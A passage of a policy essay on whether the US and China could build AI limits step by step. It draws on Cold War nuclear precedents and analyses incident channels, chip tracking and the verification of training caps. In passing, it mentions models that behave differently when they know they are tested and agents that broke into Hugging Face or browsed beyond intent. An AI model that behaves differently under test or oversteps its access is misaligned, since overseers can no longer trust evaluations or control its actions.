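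In July 1994 the State Department approved a formal exchange programme, and joint projects began in 1997. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes the programme's aims as developing arms control technology, building trust and forming lasting professional relationships. Prindle managed the China programmes at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory. In the summer of 1998 the two sides demonstrated methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material at an institute near Beijing. They also began comparing computer models of the atmosphere, which could help trace radioactive particles from a secret test.

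Chinese scientists were more cautious about seismic data. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of tremors from mining in both countries, to help analysts interpret signals from the future monitoring network. One Chinese institute said the work was outside its remit. Another, which had conducted China's nuclear tests, feared the data might reveal the tests' yields, a risk the Soviet Union had been willing to take in 1988.

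In May 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US*, quotes the committee's claim that visits to the laboratories helped China target American weapons scientists. After the report, China broke off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories, and American officials also discouraged such contact.

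The Cox committee was at least partly right about espionage. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and had probably used it to guide its own designs. But the panel also wanted a separate assessment of contacts between laboratories, which it thought could be valuable. The physicist Panofsky complained in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not weighed the benefits of scientific contact against its costs. Some members of the committee also questioned its conclusions, according to the Arms Control Association.

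Di Capua, who worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, says elaborate controls governed the exchanges from the start. Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. Both had a stake in the exchanges, and it is still unclear how much secret information, if any, leaked through them.

In 2004 Hecker tried to revive the exchanges. The Chinese general in charge wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the George W. Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", so the weapons laboratories did not resume the exchanges. American laboratories worked with China's civilian nuclear institutes instead, which led to a nuclear security training centre that opened in Beijing in 2016. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported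 a proposal by the physicist Hui Zhang to restart the laboratory exchanges with less sensitive work.

### Why the seismologists' work lasted

The seismologists were answering questions that test ban negotiators had been asking since 1958. The laboratory exchanges had vaguer aims, and the United States and China were not negotiating any bilateral limit that depended on the results. Supporters of the exchanges could cite better protection of Chinese nuclear material, but that benefit was hard to weigh against an accusation that warhead designs had been stolen.

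Seismology also put fewer secrets at risk than laboratory visits, which bring foreign scientists close to people who design weapons. Seismometers record waves that travel beyond the test site anyway. The 1988 experiment did bring scientists to a rival's test site, but only after the two governments had negotiated what each could measure.

The Group of Scientific Experts belonged to an international conference, so a scandal in one country was less likely to end it. The laboratory exchanges depended on a few supporters in Washington, and the most important of them, Charles Curtis of the Department of Energy, left in 1997. Political relations mattered too, since the Soviet Union shared its most sensitive data only after Gorbachev changed its policy.

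China also had much less nuclear testing experience than the United States or the Soviet Union. It had carried out only about 45 tests, compared with 1,054 and 715, so Americans could reasonably suspect that it would learn more than they did. The United States and China may be closer to equals in AI. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. But benchmark scores may understate the American lead, and any leak would revive the argument about who benefits.

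### Comparing tests of AI models

Bessent has said he expects the two countries to exchange practices for testing models before release. At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested topics for technical exchanges, including how to assess the risk of losing control of a model and how to test models that may behave differently once they recognize they are being tested (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Sheehan thought such exchanges could improve safety without immediately requiring binding restraints.

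Such an exchange could lead towards a limit in several steps. The two sides could first describe their tests and agree on terms. Each could then test the same model, preferably one that anyone can download, and compare scores. The 1988 experiment made a similar comparison for seismic measurements.

Suppose American testers scored a model 62 out of 100 for its ability to break into computers, while Chinese testers scored it 44. A rule against releasing models that score above 50 would fail, because the two sides would disagree about whether it applied. If they found that the American team had given the model more time for each task, they could agree on a standard test and then on a limit. AI testers would still have a harder job than seismologists measuring explosions, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

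The details of a test are the most sensitive part to share. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to score well or badly on them, and attackers could use methods of getting around a model's safeguards. Scores for unreleased models would also show a rival how far ahead or behind it was. Sharing only general methods and scores for released models would avoid most of these risks, but neither side would learn much about the other's most advanced systems, which a limit would need to cover.

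Some experts in China support at least some of the steps from joint technical work to verified limits. Xiao Qian recommends shared terminology and exchanges on evaluation, which are among the early steps. Cai Cuihong might object to the last step because she opposes security restrictions on civilian AI. Common tests would also help define the pre-release duties that Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next.

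James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations. He preferred to discuss standards and guidelines. His argument isn't much of an objection to technical work, which could produce some of the missing data. The Group of Scientific Experts began almost 18 years before negotiations started on the treaty that used its findings.

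### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

At the same event, Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, starting with what is already public, instead of negotiating detailed disclosure rules at once. Regular discussion of past cases would also help create what Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call "a habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis*.

U.S. and Chinese officials could start by separately rating the same public incidents. One candidate is the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Another is from October 2026, when security researchers reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese technology company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged some "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said it had found no deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

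Differences between the ratings would show where the two governments' definitions differed. The governments could then agree on a severity scale and on when one must notify the other. According to VOA, Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about incidents affecting nuclear command systems, so these could go at the top of the scale. A later limit could use the same scale. For example, each government might promise to suspend any type of agent that caused an incident above a certain level until its developer had fixed the fault.

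The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty suggests that the United States and China should agree on how to measure AI incidents before setting a threshold for them. Nixon and Brezhnev limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons while their experts still disagreed about how to estimate yields. The United States later spent years accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and those accusations may have been wrong.

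An incident report can reveal an unfixed security flaw, what a company's agents can do, and how the victim detected them. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories were also afraid of damaging their reputations. Paul Triolo thinks that how long the incident channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Starting with public cases would reduce the risk, but most of those so far have involved American companies, so the Americans would spend more time explaining their own failures.

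### Reporting within each country

Triolo puts domestic reporting first because neither government can warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of. He thinks the technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

Rules from 2025 require some incident reporting within each country. A California law gave large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it put lives in immediate danger. Chinese rules required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. Neither was designed for reporting between countries. The California reports go to a state office rather than the federal government, and the Chinese rules concern cyber incidents and are not specific to AI models.

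A 15-day deadline would also be too slow for a crisis. If OpenAI had waited 15 days after discovering its agents' likely role in the Hugging Face attack, officials would not have heard about it until 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began.

Domestic reporting could help with a later limit because officials would need many of the same powers to enforce one. A reporting law can require companies to keep records of their agents' activity and to hand over those records when officials demand them. After working with the records, officials could define which systems a limit should cover, then check whether their own companies were obeying it.

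Hecker says that Chinese scientists who trained at American laboratories laid the foundations of China's system for tracking nuclear material, which they first applied at two power plants. A country has to know what nuclear material it holds before it can show international inspectors that none is missing. Each government could build a similar system for AI on its own, and it would be useful at home even if the US–China dialogue collapsed.

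A government could report an incident without sharing most of the sensitive information, because the other government would mainly need to know what kind of incident had occurred, whether it was continuing and whom to call. Companies might still hide incidents from their own government if they thought the details would reach foreign competitors, so a law could forbid officials to share technical details without the company's consent. However, reporting laws would probably exempt military and intelligence agencies, whose systems a limit on military AI would have to cover.

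## Whether limits on AI could be verified

The same data centre may train a chatbot, analyse intelligence and run military software. To check a cap on AI training, a rival's inspectors would have to examine the training without learning much about the intelligence and military work. Shared tests and domestic reporting laws would help each government define a limit and enforce it at home, but each will also want to see for itself evidence that the other is complying.

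### How inspections can make a deal impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack a base or where an army is weak. A deal therefore has to show enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. They pointed out that the fear of secret cheating, a common explanation, can't be the whole explanation, because a government could prove its good conduct by opening its territory to inspectors.

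A simplified version of their model shows how these requirements can conflict. Let *G* be the gain from undetected cheating, *P* the loss to a cheater who is caught, and *d* the chance that inspections catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if *d* is at least *G*/(*G* + *P*). Let *V* be what the inspecting side gains by keeping the deal, and *S* what it could gain by exploiting secrets if it had complete access. If it learns secrets in proportion to *d*, it keeps the deal only while *d* is no more than *V*/*S*. A deal is therefore possible only if

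*G*/(*G* + *P*) ≤ *V*/*S*.

Suppose *G* and *V* are both 3 and *P* is 1. Inspections must then catch cheating at least 75 percent of the time to deter it. If *S* is 3, the inspecting side will keep the deal however much access it has. If *S* is 6, that side will keep the deal only if inspections catch cheating no more than half the time, which is too seldom to deter cheating.

Governments can avoid the problem if their own satellites and spies can detect cheating, because then nobody has to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements relied on this kind of intelligence. Where it wasn't good enough, the fear of inspectors could do serious harm. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced other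 countries that the programmes had stopped, which contributed to the 2003 war.

If the model is right, a cap is also easier to check than a ban. A state that secretly builds ten extra weapons gains little if its rival already has a hundred, but a lot if its rival has none. Similarly, one hidden training run would matter more under a complete halt to AI development than under a high cap.

### AI compared with missiles and germ weapons

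According to the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work has been applied to AI in War on the Rocks, two features of a technology affect how hard it is to verify an agreement without exposing secrets. One is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. If they can't, they need closer inspections. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is used everywhere, inspectors will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

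| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Usually. Missiles sit in silos, space rockets on large launch pads | For a few purposes | SALT limits, without inspections |
| Nuclear material | Often not. One plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material | For a few purposes | A ban on new nuclear states, with inspections |
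| Germ weapons since the 1950s | Rarely. Vaccine makers use much of the same equipment | Throughout medicine and industry | A ban without inspections |
| AI | Rarely. The difference may lie in a few files | In more and more military and civilian work | No limits |

AI is therefore more like biology than missiles, and Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. They suggest that governments regulate how states use such technologies instead of whether they possess them, though a victim may then discover a violation only after the damage is done.

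Mark Daley, the AI researcher who wrote the War on the Rocks article, thinks AI is harder to classify. The software is easy to hide, but training the largest models takes thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. When Moscow turned down Johnson's missile freeze in 1964, Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and Washington wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket looked different, which removed an obstacle that parity in missile numbers could not have. Governments could also make AI easier to classify by confining the largest training runs to registered sites.

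### Finding the chips

Most proposals limit computing power, because chips are easier to count than ideas or files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. A government must check that its rival has described its large-scale computing accurately, that this computing follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheater will choose the part where detection is least likely. If the chances of detection are 90, 90, 80 and 20 percent, the cheater has about a 20 percent chance of being caught.

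Tracking new chips is one of the more practical methods, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines needed to print them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think it is feasible to track each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and they don't expect secret factories to produce the most advanced AI chips in the coming years. But they propose halting production at any factory that can't be tracked. Beijing would probably not accept that without guarantees, because it wants its own chip industry to replace American supplies.

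Existing chips are a bigger problem. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which could fill a hundred secret sites with 10,000 chips each.

A chip's response time could also help verify its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a trusted server queries a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive. The method would reveal where a chip is, but not how it is used. A smuggler could keep the chip offline, though its failure to reply would be suspicious.

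The same paper proposes developing such checks to enforce American export controls, then using them in wider AI agreements. This is a version of the building-block theory, but Washington would impose the first step on China instead of negotiating it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American company Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in one of its chips, after American lawmakers called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If Beijing first encounters a verification method as a tool of export control, it may be hard to present that method as neutral later.

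Satellites and electricity records can help find hidden sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting analysis, notes that governments could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. But heavy, steady electricity use might come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory, so someone would still have to visit the site to check.

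Small data centres are much harder to find than large ones. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In one analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that spots data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

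The size of the site inspectors must find depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each threshold if every chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40 percent of an H100's rated speed.

| H100s at the site | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
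|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Under a limit of 10²⁷, inspectors would therefore need to find only very large sites, and would have months to do it. Under a limit of 10²⁴, they would need to find sites that satellites usually miss. These figures assume nobody disguises the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government trying hard could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

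### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors can recognise a large data centre by sight, but they can't see what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections as ready for use now, but says they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could count chips, examine seals and cameras, and compare the equipment with the owner's declaration. A training run leaves no physical residue, so they would have no equivalent of the swabs that nuclear inspectors use to find traces of enriched uranium.

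Two chip features could help with verification. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved basic software, which could record the chip's activity. Confidential computing lets two parties inspect a program and then run it on data that each keeps hidden from the other. For example, an American company could let Chinese officials test a secret model and learn only whether it passed.

Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the American developer Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions of the chip security features behind such tests, and each government would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or altered. Inspectors who relied on these features today could mistake a forged report for a genuine one.

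Devices outside the chips may be easier for both sides to trust, and technicians could add some of them to existing data centres. Network taps would record the data passing between chips, and power meters would show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. Small violations could still fall within the meters' margin of error. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips instead. These recordings would provide raw evidence for other checks but would not reveal undeclared computers.

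Inspectors could also check samples of the training itself. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, and the inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals and compare the results. Suppose a developer has divided a run into 1,000 intervals and lied about 50. Repeating 60 randomly chosen intervals would catch at least one lie about 96 percent of the time. If the developer had lied about only one interval, the chance would be 6 percent. The method is therefore better at catching large lies, such as concealing most of a run, than small ones, such as adding a little forbidden data. It also requires computers that both sides trust and better ways to spot data designed to fool the test.

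Baker and colleagues conclude that cheaters could probably get around all these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But inspections worsen the trade-off between verification and secrecy, since an engineer who spends a month in a data centre will learn far more than a power meter records.

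### Whistleblowers and spies

Human sources could reveal any kind of violation, including a secret data centre or a false declaration. Governments could start using them almost at once, through protected reporting lines, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent when 500 people know and about 10 percent when 20 do.

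Even these odds may be too high for a closed country. The Soviet germ weapons programme had a huge workforce, yet its size stayed secret for 16 years. China's government controls the press and punishes leaks severely, so whistleblowers would probably expose American violations more often than Chinese ones. American intelligence might detect some of the Chinese violations that whistleblowers don't expose, but the public could not easily check its claims.

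### Whether better tools would protect secrets

The Oxford researcher Ben Harack and his colleagues hope to weaken the trade-off with better verification tools. Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can check compliance. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) presents new tools that could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. In the inequality, these tools would raise the chance of detection and reduce what a rival could gain from the access.

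Daley objects that better analysis also makes spying easier. A rival could combine seemingly harmless records of when chips were busy with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a new model was due. It could also store the records and study them later with more powerful AI. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads its rival to demand more access.

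Politicians can exploit doubts about verification. During the test ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise treat each conceivable way of hiding a training run as proof that nobody can verify a limit.

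Daley proposes letting the inspected side audit what the monitors collect and testing the tools jointly before governments settle their positions. Researchers have shown that they can measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that this would work against a determined government. Better tools would help most when relations were already improving. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 1987 missile treaty included inspections because the trade-off between transparency and security had come to seem less severe. Gorbachev's new view of the West probably did more to bring about that change than any verification tool.

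### Military software, efficiency gains and copied models

Inspectors can learn little about many military systems by counting chips. A program that recognizes tanks in drone video may need very little computing power, and an army could install it after the inspectors leave. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks, which their methods largely don't cover. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on unauthorized development and leaves forbidden uses, including those in nuclear systems, to future work.

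The November understanding on human involvement in military operations would be especially hard to check. Inspectors might find a screen on which an officer approves a strike, but they couldn't tell whether the officer would have ten minutes to think or two seconds. Detailed records from real operations could show this, but sharing them would also show a rival how the country's military fights.

Efficiency gains weaken limits on large models too. If better methods halved the computing needed to train a model every year, one that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about three years and 1,000 in under seven. A model can also gain abilities without a new training run by using more computing when it answers questions. Baker and colleagues therefore think that a limit on a given ability can't last indefinitely. They see monitoring as a way to understand the newest models and prepare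 defences before others can build similar models. Governments could gain time by also restricting research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such restrictions. But an important new method may fit in a short document, which would be harder to find than a data centre.

A country could steal a model instead of training one. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. If Chinese hackers stole such a model from an American company, China's training records could all be accurate and still not show that it had the model. Running it for millions of users would take thousands of chips, which inspectors might notice, but a small team using it for hacking would need far fewer. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting models so that only approved chips can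 read them. This could make theft less useful, but it depends on the same chip security that attackers can probably defeat now.

Openly released models pose the opposite problem, because their release is public but nobody can control the copies. A government could easily check a promise not to publish models with certain abilities, at least if its rival complied by not publishing such models anywhere. It couldn't recall models that were already public or stop users from training them further. The 2025 draft treaty would forbid additional training beyond 10²³ operations. At the speed assumed above, 100 chips in a shipping container could reach that limit in 29 days.

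### Which limits look checkable

The ratings below assume that the two governments have agreed on definitions and that neither is certain to cheat.

| Possible limit | Main way to check it | Main gap | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public release of certain models | Watching for downloads | Copies already in circulation | Good |
| A cap on training runs above 10²⁷ operations | Satellites, chip records, inspections | Disguised or divided sites | Fairly good, for some years |
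| Safety tests before wide deployment | Confidential testing of declared models | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Possible with more research |
| A cap at 10²⁴ operations | Chip records and human sources | Small hidden sites | Poor |
| Limits on altering existing models | Human sources | A few dozen chips may be enough | Very poor |
| Bans on narrow military models, or rules on human approval | Human sources and evidence after use | Software that changes quickly and reveals secrets | Very poor |

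A ban on open-source releases looks like the easiest limit to check, but it may not be the easiest to negotiate. Cai Cuihong's objection to restricting open-source models on security grounds would apply to it, and many American developers would object too. A cap on the largest training runs would affect fewer organizations, but the side that was ahead would have more to lose.

A first verified limit on AI might therefore cover only what is easy to count, as SALT I did. A cap on the largest training runs would leave both countries free to get more out of each chip, and they would have a strong incentive to do so.

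The incident channel would do little to help verify such a cap, because it doesn't help find hidden chips or protect secrets during an inspection. A joint trial of monitoring equipment in an ordinary commercial data centre could do both, and it would require much less trust than a treaty.

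## Whether AI moves too fast for agreements in small steps

Almost nine years passed between the hotline agreement of June 1963 and SALT I in May 1972. Missiles became more numerous and more accurate in that time, but they were still recognizably the same weapon. AI may change much more in nine years. So even if small agreements make larger ones more likely, the larger ones may come too late for AI.

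### Two tempos

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported similar results. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using METR's data, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for its own hacking tasks.

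The table applies the four-month and seven-month rates to some Cold War intervals.

| Interval | Months | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow talks on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Talks on conventional forces in Europe, 1989–1990 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| SALT talks, 1969–1972 | 30 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Hotline to SALT I, 1963–1972 | 107 | 27 | 15 |
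| First seismologists' group to the comprehensive test ban, 1976–1996 | 242 | 60 | 35 |

This compares speeds and does not forecast what AI will do. Twenty-seven doublings would turn a 12-hour task into one that takes a person about 180,000 years of non-stop work, which is meaningless as a prediction. But even a few doublings could make an agreement's terms out of date before the next agreement is ready.

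Negotiating SALT took only 30 of the 107 months. For most of the rest, the Soviet Union was catching up in missiles and the two governments were not ready to negotiate. Talks can be quick when both governments want a result, so the objection that AI moves too fast is strongest if AI agreements also have to wait for a change in politics.

### How far to trust the doubling time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, whereas most jobs are messier. The people METR timed also knew little about each project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours, and an experienced employee might be much faster.

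Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen than for software tasks. A factor of 100 is less than seven doublings, so if both time horizons doubled every four months, screen tasks would be only about 27 months behind, though nobody knows whether they will improve as fast as software tasks.

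The estimated task lengths may also be wrong. METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting them could cut the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out no cut at all or one as large as 60 percent. A 30 percent cut would erase about two months of measured progress. An error in the doubling rate would matter more, and estimates of that rate have changed quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the doubling time for its hacking tasks was eight months, which would allow only 13 doublings in a period as long as the one between the hotline and SALT I. AISI calls its fitted curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

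Many forecasters expect slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, said 2028. At the time of the survey, the best models had reached 1.5 hours. If that length doubled every four months, they would reach eight hours in about ten months, but the experts' date implies that each doubling would take a year and a half to two years. At that rate, the length would double about five times in the nine years.

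The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI broadly as capable as skilled people, was 2047. If they are right, there may be time for several rounds of small agreements. Progress could also stall for lack of chips or electricity, or because better judgement requires a new kind of model. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, but it sells AI and so has an interest in that view.

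### Private companies hold the technology

In 1963 the American and Soviet governments owned the bombs and ran the tests, so Kennedy could promise that the United States would not test in the atmosphere and be sure that no American company would. Private companies now build the most advanced AI models, and governments learn much of what they know about AI progress from those companies. For example, Anthropic reported from its own records that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

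A president who agreed to a limit on AI would still need the legal power to make companies obey it, and getting that power from Congress could take longer than the negotiations. But the American government already has considerable power over the industry. It decides which chips companies may export, and on 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times. If he kept to that, officials could enforce a limit on American computing more easily, because more of it would be in the United States.

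Companies can also act faster than governments. Anthropic says one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pause by one company could start something like Osgood's exchange of concessions, but that company would risk falling behind its American competitors as well as its Chinese ones.

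### The belief in a decisive lead

Trump's remark that whoever wins SI wins implies that second place may be worth very little. Chris McGuire told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. Both governments have reason to keep going if they think they can win.

This belief makes cheating more attractive, so inspections have to catch more of it. In the simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, with the loss from being caught still set at 1, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 75 percent when the gain from cheating is 3 to 99 percent when the gain is 99. A government that expected a decisive victory might also think nobody could punish it afterwards, and then almost no inspection system would deter it.

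Fast progress makes cheating more tempting. At a rate of one doubling every four months, a country that secretly continued development for a year while its rival paused would gain an eightfold lead in the length of task its models could complete.

A lead in AI may be less decisive than leaders think, because rivals can copy or steal models, but leaders will act on what they believe. Confidence in a lead can make small agreements easier. Kyle Chan told AFP that Trump's belief that America is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks, according to The Straits Times. But that belief also gives Trump little reason to accept a limit on AI.

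### Proposals to start with a large agreement

The fullest case for going straight to a large agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

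The group argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments should set limits well before that point. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control who runs it as well as limit training. Delay also makes verification harder, because more chips spread around the world and governments have more time to build secret data centres.

According to research the group cites, better methods also cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit set today at 10²⁴ operations would have to fall by a factor of roughly 18,000 over almost nine years, to about 6 × 10¹⁹, to stop models of the same ability. A single invention can also cut the computing needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

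If this is right, the time small agreements take is a drawback even when they work. Suppose an incident channel takes two years to set up and makes a later treaty somewhat easier to negotiate. In those two years, the computing power needed for a dangerous model could fall to a ninth of what it was, which might make the treaty much harder to verify.

The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. It would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored building. The group accepts that the treaty would give up America's lead, cost industry a great deal and risk exposing secrets. It also thinks that if only the United States and China paused, developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years.

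Other proposals would slow AI down without stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group recommends this scenario, in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries keep developing AI, but slowly. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the deal would ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, but the economy would still roughly double each year.

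*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that inspired the draft treaty. It finds that the book contains much less argument for two claims the policy depends on: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. A reader could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still doubt that a treaty attempted today would succeed.

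### Whether governments would accept one

The disarmament plans of 1946 to 1961 failed mainly because governments would not accept their terms, and a large AI agreement faces the same problem now. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi's remarks on AI safety there did not mention slowing down.

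The Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees that the political will does not yet exist, so an appendix to the draft treaty describes one way to reach it in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. Limits would come after that. The group calls the sequence hypothetical rather than a recommendation, but it lists AI hotlines among the measures governments could take today.

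Even advocates of a large agreement see a use for small ones. Unlike many supporters of the building-block theory, they choose the final limit first and then ask which steps would prepare for it. On that view, a channel would be a poor use of time if officials learned nothing from it about training runs or chips.

Whether to proceed in small steps depends on how soon AI will pass the point after which a limit would no longer help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct attempt at a verified limit would take two years and have a 5 percent chance of success. Going step by step would take four agreements of two years each, and if each had a 70 percent chance of success, the overall chance would be 24 percent. But the four agreements would take eight years in total, and each year there is some chance that AI passes that point.

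| Yearly chance that it becomes too late | Direct attempt succeeds in time | Four steps succeed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 16% |
| 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 23% | 3% | 3% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.4% |

With these numbers, small steps are better unless the yearly chance exceeds about 23 percent. People who expect superintelligence within three years can therefore disagree about strategy with people who expect it in the 2040s, even if they agree about diplomacy. In practice, the choice is less stark because officials could draft a large treaty while running an incident channel.

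### Agreement after a shock

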